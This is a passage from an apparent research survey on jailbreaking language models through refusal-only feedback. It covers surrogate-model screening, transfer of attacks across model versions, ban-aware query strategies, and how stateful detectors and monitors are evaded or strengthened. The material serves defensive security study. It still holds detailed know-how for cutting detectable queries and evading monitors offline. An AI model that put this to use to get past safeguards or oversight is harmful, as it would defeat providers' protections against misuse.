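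Feedback may not explain TAP's lead on the newer models. In the first test, TAP was already ahead after one query, before it had seen any reply, so its wording must have been better from the start. The researchers' own attack, like Best-of-N, doesn't use the target's earlier replies. With 20 queries, it succeeded on an average of 70% of requests across the three newer models, compared with 35% for TAP. At budgets this small, the quality of each attempt seems to matter more than what the attacker learns from the previous one.

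The attackers in this study also used a small language model to write their attempts, and a stronger one might make better use of replies. Replacing the small model with another of similar size raised PAIR's success rate after 100 queries from 54.4% to 62.6%.

Counting all queries equally ignores the sender's risk of being banned. The interface marked 40% of the new attack's queries to Claude Sonnet 4.6 as filtered, and on an ordinary account, each of those could bring a ban closer. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* (February 2026) that one bit per query was enough to defeat classifiers deployed by Anthropic and OpenAI. Those attacks used far larger budgets, of 660,000 and 800,000 queries, and ran on accounts exempt from bans.

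## How a close surrogate helps against a language model

An attacker who sees only refusals from a commercial model can still see every probability on an open model running on their own computer, and can use that model as a surrogate. With image classifiers, the surrogate's gradient helped steer the search, and the target's labels corrected it. Because text is discrete, a surrogate is most useful against a language model for screening. The attacker tries many candidate wordings on it, drops those that score badly, and sends only the rest to the target. The attacker then needs only one bit from the target per candidate, indicating whether it worked.

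### What screening saves

Suppose one candidate in 1,000 works on the target, and the outcomes are independent. The attacker then needs 1,000 queries on average to find a working candidate. If screening raises the chance to one in 20, the average falls to 20. For a 95% chance of at least one success, the attacker needs about 3,000 queries without screening and 59 with it.

How good does the surrogate have to be? By Bayes' rule,

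$$\frac{P(\text{works}\mid\text{pass})}{P(\text{fails}\mid\text{pass})}=\frac{P(\text{works})}{P(\text{fails})}\times\frac{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{works})}{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{fails})}.$$

Here the odds must rise from 1:999 to 1:19, so a candidate that works on the target must be about 53 times as likely to pass the screen as one that doesn't. The table shows a screen that achieves this ratio.

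| | Would work on the target | Would fail on the target | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before screening | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |
| After screening | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

This screen discards half of the working candidates but still saves 98% of the queries to the target. The attacker needs more computing, since each success on the target takes 2,000 trials on the surrogate, but the provider never sees those trials. The surrogate's success rate matters much less than whether it ranks candidates in roughly the same order as the target. If its ranking is unrelated to the target's, working and failing candidates pass equally often and the screen saves no queries.

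### PAL and its need for log-probabilities

In *PAL*, Sitawarin, Mu and colleagues (2024) brought this idea from images to text. They believed theirs was the first practical attack of its kind on language models. Their surrogate, which they call a proxy, was the small open model Vicuna 7B. They attacked two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, as well as Meta's Llama 2 7B, which they treated as if it were served through OpenAI's interface.

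The attack used the proxy's gradients to generate candidates and the proxy's scores to cut each batch from 128 to 32. This filter removed only three candidates in four, far fewer than the screen in the example above. The attack then used the target's own scores to choose which of the 32 to keep, which required the top five log-probabilities and logit bias. Sitawarin and colleagues write that the attack can't run on an interface that offers neither log-probabilities nor logit bias.

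They allowed up to 25,000 queries for each of 50 harmful requests and judged the answers by hand. The table compares their results with TAP, which uses the target's written replies and no scores. Query counts and costs are averages for successful attacks only.

| Target | Method | Success rate | Queries | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | TAP | 4% | 66 | $3.85 |
| Llama 2 7B | Random search, no proxy | 26% | not given | $0.60 |
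| Llama 2 7B | PAL | 48% | 10,700 | $1.54 |
| Llama 2 7B | PAL, tuned proxy | 42% | 13,400 | $1.93 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, June 2023 | TAP | 80% | 23 | $1.34 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, June 2023 | PAL | 78% | 1,700 | $0.24 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, June 2023 | PAL, tuned proxy | 84% | 2,800 | $0.40 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, November 2023 | TAP | 58% | 29 | $1.68 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, November 2023 | PAL | 70% | 3,700 | $0.53 |
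| GPT-3.5 Turbo, November 2023 | PAL, tuned proxy | 74% | 6,100 | $0.88 |

The best evidence that the proxy helps comes from attacks on Llama 2 7B with and without it. Both attacks used the target's log-probabilities, and adding the proxy raised the success rate from 26% to 48%. The gain is probably real, but its size is uncertain because the test used only 50 requests.

TAP needed far fewer queries than PAL but cost more, because it paid GPT-4 to judge each attempt. On the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, the two methods succeeded about equally often, one with 23 queries and no scores and the other with 1,700 queries and scores. (The TAP results for that model and for Llama 2 7B come from an earlier paper with a slightly different test of success.)

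Tuning the proxy on the target's replies during the attack had mixed results. The success rate rose by six and four points on the two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and fell by six on Llama 2 7B. Each difference amounts to only two or three requests and could be chance. The cost per success rose by 25% to 67%. Tuning did make the proxy follow the target more closely. In the plotted runs, the untuned proxy's loss rose or levelled off while the target's fell, but with tuning both fell together.

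PAL is now mainly of historical interest. GPT-6 Astra returns no log-probabilities, so an attacker would have to do all of the ranking with the proxy and use the target only for the final check.

### Proxies in a 2026 bandit study

A proxy can also help an attacker choose among jailbreaks that other people have published. Shukla, Ritik and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane*, did this with bandit algorithms, which learn by trial and error which option succeeds most often. These algorithms need no scores from the target, only a judgement of whether each attempt succeeded. The researchers trained them on 70 known jailbreaks and 9,036 harmful requests, then tested them on 1,239 other requests.

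In one test, the algorithm did all its learning on a proxy before attacking the target, so none of the 9,036 exploratory queries went to the target. The table gives the results for Google's open model Gemma 3 27B.

| Model used for learning | Relation to the target | Success on Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | The target itself | 89% |
| Gemma 3 12B | Smaller sibling | 87% |
| Gemma 3 4B | Much smaller sibling | 82% |
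| Llama 3.3 70B | Another company's model | 88% |

All three proxies worked almost as well as the target itself. But the unrelated Llama model did as well as the 12B sibling and better than the 4B one, so this test provides no evidence that a proxy has to be close to its target. In another of the study's tests, repeat runs of the same algorithm typically differed by about three points, so the gaps between 87%, 88% and 89% are too small to mean much.

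One likely explanation is that some jailbreaks work on almost every model. Sixteen of the 70 had an average success rate of at least 60% across the study's 15 open models. A proxy then only has to show which jailbreaks are strong in general, and any reasonably typical model can do that. The requests were also fairly easy to get answered, since the models answered about 44% of them without a jailbreak.

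A close surrogate might matter more when the target is unusual. OpenAI's gpt-oss models were vulnerable to different jailbreaks from the other models. On the 20B version, a bandit algorithm that learned on the model itself reached a 49% success rate, while one of the strongest jailbreaks against other models succeeded only 6% of the time. An attacker who had learned on a typical model might well have picked that jailbreak.

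Gemma 3 27B also judged whether the replies, including its own, were harmful. Shukla and colleagues measured its accuracy as a judge at 94.7%, but a model may be a poor judge of answers it gave itself. Any such bias would affect all four rows, so it matters more for the absolute success rates than for the comparison between them.

The researchers also used what they had learned on Llama 3.1 8B to attack xAI's commercial model Grok, and succeeded 21% of the time. They call this test preliminary, and the rate changed with the model's settings and the time of day. They don't report how often a randomly chosen jailbreak would have worked on Grok, so we can't tell from the 21% how much the proxy helped.

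### Measuring similarity between models

A better test of closeness needs many pairs of models and a way to measure how alike they are. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, compared 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They gave each model 10,000 harmless prompts and recorded its internal activity. For each prompt, they listed the 100 others that the model represented most similarly. If $G$ and $G'$ are the sets of neighbouring pairs for two models, their similarity is

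$$m=\frac{|G\cap G'|}{|G\cup G'|}.$$

If two models share 60 of their 100 neighbours for every prompt, their combined lists contain 140 different neighbours, so their similarity is 60/140, or 0.43. Pairs of models rarely scored above 0.5.

The researchers then ran 10,329 jailbreak attempts on every model, ten times each, and checked whether a jailbreak's average strength on one model predicted its success on another. They measured the chance that a jailbreak that works on the target scored higher on the surrogate than one that fails, which is what matters for screening. Very similar pairs never predicted each other badly. Some dissimilar pairs also predicted each other well, as Llama and Gemma did in the bandit study. A close surrogate was therefore a safe choice for the attacker, though a distant one sometimes worked too. The link between similarity and prediction was stronger among models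 with at least 14 billion parameters.

Similar models usually also share a developer and training data, so a correlation can't show that similarity itself causes transfer. To test whether it does, Angell and colleagues made surrogates more like their targets by training them on the targets' answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. In one pair, a Gemma target and a Qwen surrogate, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42, or from about 44 shared neighbours in 100 to 59. Jailbreaks transferred better after this training in all three pairs tested. An attacker can train a surrogate this way without sending the target a harmful request.

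This was a clearer gain than PAL got from tuning, perhaps because PAL's proxy learned from short fragments that the target returned during an attack, while these surrogates learned from tens of thousands of full answers. But training barely changed the similarity of two models from the same family, probably because they were already close.

Even a close surrogate is useless if the attack is weak. In *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users*, Yang, Stevanoski and colleagues (2025) attacked a version of Llama 3.1 8B that Meta had trained to resist prompt injections. Their surrogate was Llama 3 8B with an earlier version of the same defence. A strong attack developed on this surrogate succeeded on the target 63.9% of the time without any feedback from it. Surrogates from the Mistral and Qwen families gave 0%. A standard attack developed on the close surrogate also gave 0%,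 because it had failed on the surrogate too. The strong attack relied on snapshots saved during the surrogate's training, which an outsider wouldn't normally have for a commercial model.

### From a parent model to its fine-tuned versions

Many companies build products by fine-tuning a public model, so an attacker may have the original model. Tan, Wen and colleagues studied this case in *One Leak Away* (2025), using eight released chat models that already had safety training. They fine-tuned each one on five harmless tasks, such as coding and maths, and attacked the fine-tuned models without querying them during the search.

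A standard gradient attack succeeded against fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 7B 47.4% of the time when the attacker ran it directly on them, and 24.4% when the attacker ran it on their parent. Averaged over all eight parents, the rates were about 50% and 22%, so an attacker with the parent lost more than half of the successes available to one with the exact weights. This happened even though the fine-tuning was light, with a single pass through the data, and barely changed the models' refusals of plain harmful requests.

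An attack designed to survive fine-tuning more than made up for that loss, with an average success rate of 76%. Its design used other fine-tuned versions that an attacker could make locally. The matching parent was usually the best surrogate for this attack, but unrelated parents often gave success rates above 60%.

Further changes to the target had modest effects. Compressing the model's weights to 8 or 4 bits, as companies do to save memory, changed this attack's success rate by at most about two percentage points on average. Additional training on human preferences lowered it from 75% to 67%.

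Tan and colleagues also propose a defence in which the company secretly rearranges the parent's weights before fine-tuning, without changing its outputs. In their tests on four families of models, this cut the attack's success rate from 67–89% to 18–31%. The rearranged parent behaves exactly like the public one, so any protection must come from the fine-tuning taking a different course. The defence assumes that the attacker has only the public parent, because someone who steals the finished weights gets the rearranged version.

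### From an old version to a new one

Two generations of a model usually differ much more than a model does before and after light fine-tuning. Mitra (2026), in *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, developed attacks on each of four generations of Gemma and replayed them on the others. Between 12.3% and 33.7% of the attacks produced a harmful answer on the generation they were made for, but only 1.4% to 7.9% did on the other generations.

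| Target | Plain requests | Attacks from other generations | Attacks made on the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1 | 5.2% | 4.7–7.9% | 21.3% |
| Gemma 3 | 11.3% | 4.5–6.7% | 33.7% |
| Gemma 4 | 4.6% | 1.4–2.8% | 12.3% |

In most of these cases, the transferred attacks did no better than sending the harmful request with no jailbreak. The comparison is rough, because the two sets contained different mixes of requests. The transferred set also included many attacks that had failed even on the model generation they were made for, which a real attacker would have dropped. But 33.7% of the set succeeded on Gemma 3 and 2.4% on Gemma 4, so even with those failures excluded, at most about 7% of the attacks that worked on Gemma 3 also worked on Gemma 4.

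Transfer looks much better if every reply that isn't a refusal counts as a success. By that measure, 44% to 52% of the replayed attacks succeeded on Gemma 1 and Gemma 3, and 14% to 18% on Gemma 4, but most of those replies contained nothing harmful. An attacker who sees only whether the model refused could easily conclude that an old model's jailbreaks still work.

Mitra ran only three searches per generation, and the models differ in design and size (7 billion to 31 billion parameters) as well as age. *REPRO* (2026) gives the opposite impression. It reports that attacks found on earlier versions of Grok often worked on later ones with little adaptation, but it gives no transfer rates.

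A large public contest adds evidence about commercial models, although it tested prompt injections instead of jailbreaks. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), the organisers took 2,679 attacks that had each beaten at least one of 13 models and reran them on those 13 and two others. The attacks succeeded 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on the newer Gemini 3 Pro.

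Attacks that had originally beaten a robust model transferred much better than those that had beaten a weak one. The 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model in the contest, succeeded on 44% to 81% of tries against each of the other models. None of the attacks that had beaten the much weaker Qwen3 VL 235B worked on Opus. A weak surrogate may therefore pass too many candidates that a robust target will reject.

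Apart from attacks that had already succeeded against Opus itself, only those that had succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from the same family, worked on Opus more than 10% of the time. Attacks that had succeeded against GPT-5, GPT-5.1 or Grok 4 worked 1% to 5% of the time. This is consistent with a closely related model being a better surrogate. But Sonnet was also the second most robust model, so the attacks that succeeded against it may just have been stronger, and the contest can't separate the two explanations. Contestants could also adapt an attack from one model to another, which may have inflated all of these rates.

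### Stolen weights as a surrogate

None of these studies tested a stolen copy of a commercial model against the deployed system, so they can only suggest what a thief would gain. That gain depends on how the copy differs from the deployed model.

An attacker who steals an exact copy of the model should be able to use it to predict the model's own refusals almost perfectly, so the provider gains very little by withholding log-probabilities. Randomness would still cause some failures. When the contest's organisers reran successful attacks on the same models, the attacks didn't always work again, though they worked at least half the time on the Claude and GPT models. The attacker could reduce this problem by testing each candidate repeatedly on the copy. If a candidate works in 90 of 100 trials there, and the deployed model runs under the same conditions, it should take 1.1 queries on average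 to succeed. Hidden instructions from the provider or different sampling settings could make the real number higher.

**An older version** of the model could help an attacker nearly as much as a copy of the current one, or hardly at all. The fine-tuning results suggest that many attacks still work after light retraining, especially those designed to survive it, while the Gemma results suggest that most fail against a new generation. A provider that discovers a theft could therefore make the stolen copy less useful by retraining the model. We don't know how much retraining that would take, but the fine-tuning in Tan and colleagues' tests was too light to rely on.

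An attacker can't use a copy without the deployed filters to find out which candidates those filters will block. Suppose one candidate in 50 gets past the model, one in 1,000 gets past the filters, and the two are independent. Without the copy, the attacker needs 50,000 queries on average. Screening on the copy might raise the chance of getting past the model to 90%, which would cut the average to about 1,100, a 45-fold reduction. The remaining queries are all spent on getting past the filters, and each still gives the attacker only one bit. The true average could be higher, because a request plain enough for the model to answer well may also be easier for a filter to recognise.

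The copy would also help the thief work out where a refusal came from. If a candidate works reliably on the copy but the deployed system keeps refusing it, something outside the weights is probably responsible. Making all refusals look alike, as McKenzie and colleagues advise, would therefore hide less from the thief than from other attackers.

Angell and colleagues recommend external classifiers for a related reason. They argue that stronger safety training can't prevent an attacker from imitating a model by training on its harmless answers. A provider can inspect and update a separate classifier without changing the model. It can also store the classifier apart from the weights, so a thief who takes one doesn't automatically get the other.

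## When every blocked query can cost the attacker an account

Earlier sections count all queries equally, but a platform that filters harmful content treats blocked queries differently. A user can upload a thousand holiday photographs without attracting attention, but may lose their account if the filter blocks their pictures ten times. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023) therefore argue in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* that the total number of queries is the wrong measure of an attack's efficiency.

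They call a query flagged if the classifier puts it in a class that the platform wants to keep out. Only the classifier's decision counts. A photograph of a puppy that the filter mistakes for pornography is a flagged query, and a successful adversarial example is an unflagged one. The attacker's cost is

$$\text{cost} = Q_{\text{total}}\,c_0 + Q_{\text{flagged}}\,c_{\text{flagged}},$$

where $c_0$ is the price of any query and $c_{\text{flagged}}$ is the extra price of a flagged one.

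To estimate how much worse a flagged query is for an attacker than an unflagged one, the researchers looked at the rules that platforms published in 2023. Facebook let users put 1,000 photographs in an album, but stopped them from posting for a day after seven violations and for 30 days after ten. Twitter allowed 2,400 posts a day. The researchers concluded that one flagged query sets an attacker back as much as roughly 1,000 to 10,000 unflagged ones. They call this an educated guess, since platforms reveal little about their filters.

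### Why classifiers flag half the queries

An attacker who sees only labels learns most from inputs that could get either label, so the attack works along the decision boundary. When HopSkipJump tests random directions from a point on a flat boundary, about half of the test images are flagged. About half of the queries in a binary search for the boundary are flagged too.

The table gives the median number of queries each attack needed to evade the original label on an ImageNet classifier. The first four attacks had to reach a typical change of about 6.6 brightness levels per pixel value. The last two had to keep the largest change to any pixel value within 8 levels.

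| Attack | Share flagged | Flagged queries | All queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opt Attack | 51% | 4,975 | 9,731 |
| Boundary Attack | 84% | 3,843 | 4,555 |
| Sign-OPT | 53% | 1,528 | 2,873 |
| HopSkipJump | 54% | 953 | 1,752 |
| HopSkipJump, largest change | 50% | 1,789 | 3,591 |
| RayS, largest change | 74% | 244 | 328 |

Even RayS, the most efficient attack, made 244 flagged queries for one picture. If a provider banned accounts after ten violations, the attacker would lose the account less than 5% of the way through the attack.

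### Fewer flagged queries, many more unflagged ones

Debenedetti and colleagues redesigned these attacks by treating a flagged query like the broken egg in an old puzzle. Someone with one egg wants to find the highest floor of a building from which it can fall without breaking. They have to start at the bottom and go up one floor at a time, because a broken egg ends the search.

Suppose the boundary could lie at any of 10,000 positions on the line between an unflagged picture and the original. A binary search takes about 14 queries, of which about seven are flagged. Moving one position at a time from the unflagged end takes up to 10,000 queries, but only one is flagged. If two flagged queries are acceptable, a coarse search followed by a fine one takes at most about 200 queries.

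This works for measuring the distance to the boundary, but not for HopSkipJump's test moves, because the attacker can't tell in advance which directions are safe. The researchers therefore gave HopSkipJump the older gradient estimate from the Opt Attack, which measures a full distance in every direction. They prove that, for an image with $d$ pixel values and under certain smoothness conditions, the number of flagged queries grows more slowly with this estimate than with Sign-OPT's by a factor of $d^2$, but the gain they measured was far smaller.

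| Redesigned attack | Flagged queries divided by | Unflagged queries multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Opt Attack | 7.3 | 352 |
| Opt Attack, two-stage search | 4.1 | 4.6 |
| Sign-OPT | 1.8 | 387 |
| HopSkipJump | 1.6 | 1,419 |
| RayS | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| RayS, two-stage search | 1.8 | 0.9 |

Across all the tests, the redesigned attacks made 1.5 to 7.3 times fewer flagged queries. The attack that was originally the most wasteful improved the most. The redesigned Opt Attack made 686 flagged queries, compared with 953 for the ordinary HopSkipJump. Only the two-stage version of RayS improved on both counts, because it also stopped measuring a distance once that distance was clearly shorter than the previous one.

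The researchers also tried RayS on 200 pictures against a commercial detector of sexual images. The original attack needed 225 queries per picture, 172 of them flagged, and the redesigned one needed 311, with 79 flagged. The changes to the pictures were noticeable, at up to 32 brightness levels. This service sells classification, so it doesn't penalise customers for submitting such pictures. The researchers estimate that on a platform that restricts an account after seven violations, the original attack would use up about 25 accounts per picture and the redesigned one about 12.

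### One attack at two cost ratios

Whether the redesign is worth it depends on how much a flagged query costs relative to an ordinary one. For HopSkipJump, the table's factors imply about 611 flagged queries and 1.13 million unflagged ones after the redesign.

| Extra cost of a flagged query | Ordinary HopSkipJump | Redesigned HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,752 + 9,530 ≈ 11,000 | 1,134,000 + 6,110 ≈ 1,140,000 |
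| 10,000 | 1,752 + 9,530,000 ≈ 9,532,000 | 1,134,000 + 6,110,000 ≈ 7,244,000 |

The redesigned attack costs about 100 times as much as the ordinary one at a ratio of 10, but 24% less at a ratio of 10,000. The two break even at a ratio of about 3,300, within the range the researchers estimated for real platforms. They accept that such attacks may not be worth their cost against a real security system.

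### A search that adjusts to the price

*Rewriting the Budget* objects that the 2023 redesign treats unflagged queries as free. It charges 1 for an unflagged query and $c^*$ for a flagged one:

$$\text{total cost} = N_{\text{flagged}}\,c^* + N_{\text{unflagged}}.$$

The paper gives the example of an attacker on X, formerly Twitter, who loses an account after ten violations and also has to open a new one after reaching the daily limit of 2,400 posts. According to the paper, the redesigned HopSkipJump makes about a million unflagged queries for every 100 flagged ones. The flagged queries would use up 10 accounts and the unflagged ones about 400. The 2023 figures imply only about 185,000 unflagged queries per 100 flagged ones, but these would still use up 77 accounts.

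The new framework replaces binary search's even split of the remaining line with a split in the ratio 1 to $c^*$, with the short piece at the unflagged end. If $c^*$ is 9, the next query is a tenth of the way from the unflagged end. When the boundary is equally likely to be anywhere on the line, the classifier flags one such query in ten, so the average query costs 1.8, compared with 5 for binary search. Each reply carries only 0.47 bits of information instead of 1, but the cost per bit still falls from 5 to 3.8. At $c^* = 1{,}000$, binary search cost about 2.5 times as much as the new search in the paper's tests. As $c^*$ grows without limit, the new search becomes the one-position-at-a-time search of 2023.

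The framework also keeps HopSkipJump's gradient estimate but centres the test perturbations on a point inside the unflagged region, away from the boundary. The classifier then flags fewer of them, and the estimate gives each flagged one more weight. The theory behind this assumes that the boundary is flat nearby.

The next table gives the median change on ImageNet pictures, in brightness levels per pixel value, for two attacks and their adjusted versions.

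| $c^*$ | Total budget | HopSkipJump | Adjusted | SurFree | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10,000 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| 5 | 15,000 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 3.4 | 2.3 |
| 100 | 150,000 | 3.1 | 1.4 | 3.4 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 250,000 | 15.6 | 8.1 | 11.5 | 5.0 |

HopSkipJump gained little when each flagged query counted as only two or five ordinary ones, but its change shrank by about half at the higher ratios. The last row also shows how well a high penalty for flagged queries protects the classifier. A budget of 250,000 allows at most 250 flagged queries there, and both attacks ended with much larger changes than in the row above, despite the bigger budget. But when the researchers counted only flagged queries, their versions still beat the redesigned HopSkipJump by a wide margin. The 2023 counts were therefore only an upper limit on what an attacker needs, and these may be too.

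### Detecting a search across queries

A provider that bans users after a set number of violations only has to count them. Stateful detection also stores past queries and looks for signs that someone is searching for a successful attack, including among queries that the classifier didn't flag. Chen, Carlini and Wagner proposed it for image classifiers in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019). Their detector converts each picture into a list of numbers that captures what it looks like, then compares it with earlier pictures from the same account. If the new picture is too close to the 50 most similar earlier ones, the detector bans the account.

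If a provider stores each account's queries separately, an attacker can avoid detection by spreading queries across many accounts. *Blacklight* (2020) uses one store for all users and rejects any query whose fingerprint is too similar to an earlier one. According to *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023), this reduced the success rate of leading attacks to as low as 0%. The *Blacklight* paper estimates that even if the provider emptied the store every day, an attacker who waited for each reset would need about three years to finish the fastest successful attack.

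These results held only for attackers who didn't adapt to the detector. In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) tested attackers who did, and the attackers' success rates against four detectors, including Blacklight, rose from almost 0% to almost 100%. A detector's rejections are a kind of refusal-only feedback, and attackers learned enough from them about its rules to defeat it. *The Adaptive Arms Race* (2023) concludes that only tests with a properly adaptive attacker can show how well a stateful defence works.

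### Monitoring language-model users

Someone searching for a jailbreak by trial and error leaves a conspicuous record because nearly all their attempts fail. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) treats repeated near-duplicates of refused prompts as a strong sign of such a search.

Other kinds of misuse produce no refusals for the provider to count. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) studies harmful tasks that a user splits into separate, innocent-looking questions. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, Llama Guard 3, a small safety classifier from Meta, scored 0.71 at detecting individual jailbreak prompts and 0.60 at detecting the innocent-looking questions. Training it on examples of each raised these scores to 0.89 and 0.76.

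Detection improved when the researchers judged users instead of single prompts. They kept up to 30 of each user's most suspicious queries, out of as many as 400, and asked a model whether they formed a harmful pattern. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, the score rose from 0.71 to 0.86, but with the smaller trained classifier it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. False alarms became much more common when harmful queries made up a small share of a user's traffic. *Magnet* (2026) also found that detectors limited to one session miss a goal spread over many, and recommends tracking what a user has got the system to produce over time.

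Bans could make attacks on deployed classifiers much more expensive. When UK AISI ran such attacks, its 660,000 queries against Anthropic's classifiers cost about $330, and its 800,000 against OpenAI's cost about $210. The institute's accounts were exempt from bans, but it expects that ordinary accounts would have been banned after repeated flags. If Anthropic's classifiers had flagged half of the 660,000 queries and each account had been banned at its tenth flag, the attack would have used up 33,000 accounts. Even at a dollar each, the accounts would have cost 100 times as much as the queries.

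The institute concludes that providers should look for suspicious patterns across many interactions, because better classifiers alone may not stop such attacks. It shared the results before publication, and both companies developed countermeasures. Anthropic describes the classifiers on its later model Claude Fable 5 as one layer alongside access controls, safety training and offline monitoring.

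### Accounts, privacy and false alarms

A ban sets an attacker back only by the money and effort needed to open a new account. *The Adaptive Arms Race* notes that some stateful defences assume that the provider can link queries to individual users and that those users hardly cooperate. Still, one defence against model stealing forced attackers to create as many as 65 accounts to copy a single model, according to *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*. Brown and colleagues suggest that stronger identity or payment checks would make new accounts more expensive, and that switching between accounts may itself look unusual. They also cite a cyber-espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted partly by banning the accounts involved, even though many individual requests had looked plausible.

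These checks also affect people with good reasons to stay anonymous, such as journalists or people asking about an illness. Monitoring itself reduces privacy, because a provider can compare new queries with old ones only if it stores the old ones or something computed from them. A fingerprint like Blacklight's reveals less than the image it came from. Recognising a harmful project spread over weeks of conversation requires much more information, including what the conversations were about. A shorter retention period protects users better but gives a patient attacker more chances to start again.

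Because attackers are rare, even an accurate detector can flag mostly innocent users. Suppose that 100 of a service's million users are attackers, and a detector catches 90% of attackers while wrongly flagging 1% of everyone else. It would flag 90 attackers and about 10,000 innocent users. Banning every flagged account would do more harm than slowing those accounts or having a person review them first.

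Honest work can also look like an attack. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) notes that harmless queries are sometimes similar enough to set off detectors that compare queries one pair at a time. A safety researcher testing how a model handles rewordings of a harmful request produces almost the same record as an attacker. The UK institute's exempt accounts are one solution, but they help only researchers the provider already knows.

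Withholding log-probabilities makes this problem worse, because a developer may repeat a query to estimate the model's confidence, and a similarity detector could easily mistake that developer for an attacker.

### Why bans and hidden scores reinforce each other

Hiding log-probabilities forces an attacker to send more queries, and each one is another chance for the provider to notice. In the earlier calculation, an attacker comparing two prompts that the model refuses 99% and 98% of the time needed about 20 queries with log-probabilities and 4,600 without. Suppose every refusal carries a one-in-1,000 chance of a ban. An attacker with log-probabilities would finish the comparison without being banned about 98% of the time. An attacker who can only count refusals would receive about 4,530 of them and avoid a ban about 1% of the time, so they would almost always need more than one account to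 finish.

The effect is smaller for images. An attacker with scores usually starts from the original picture, as Debenedetti and colleagues note, so nearly all of their queries are flagged, while some of a label-only attacker's are not. In the published results for Inception-v3, RayS needed 3.8 times as many queries as the score-based Square attack. If the classifier flagged 74% of RayS's queries, as in the test above, and all of Square's, RayS would have 2.8 times as many flagged queries. Hiding scores would still increase the number of flagged queries, but by a smaller factor than the total number of queries.

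Bans also do little against someone who needs only one harmful answer and gets it early. They work best against long searches, such as the search for a jailbreak that works on many requests.

### When a surrogate weakens detection

A provider can't detect a search that runs on someone else's computer. An attack developed entirely on a surrogate sends the target no flagged queries until the attacker tries the finished result, which often fails. Screening also reduces queries to the target, in the earlier example from an average of 1,000 to 20. If each refusal carries a one-in-1,000 chance of a ban, this raises the account's chance of surviving the search from about 37% to 98%.

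An attacker without a good surrogate may have to train one on the target's replies. Debenedetti and colleagues point out that the training data has to include examples the target flags, so collecting it can also lose the attacker accounts. An attacker with a similar public model or a stolen copy of the target avoids those losses.

The monitor can also be the weak point if an attacker can run a copy of it. Aremu, Ognev and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking*, tested monitors that mistakenly flagged 1% of harmless replies. Attackers who searched offline, where the provider could not see them, evaded every existing monitor in the study at least 79% of the time.

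The researchers' own monitor more than halved that rate. They trained the language model so that its internal activity moves in a secret direction whenever its answer breaks the rules, and the monitor checks for that movement. An attacker who knows everything except the secret key can practise only on copies with different keys. A provider that fears theft would therefore have to protect the key as well as the weights.
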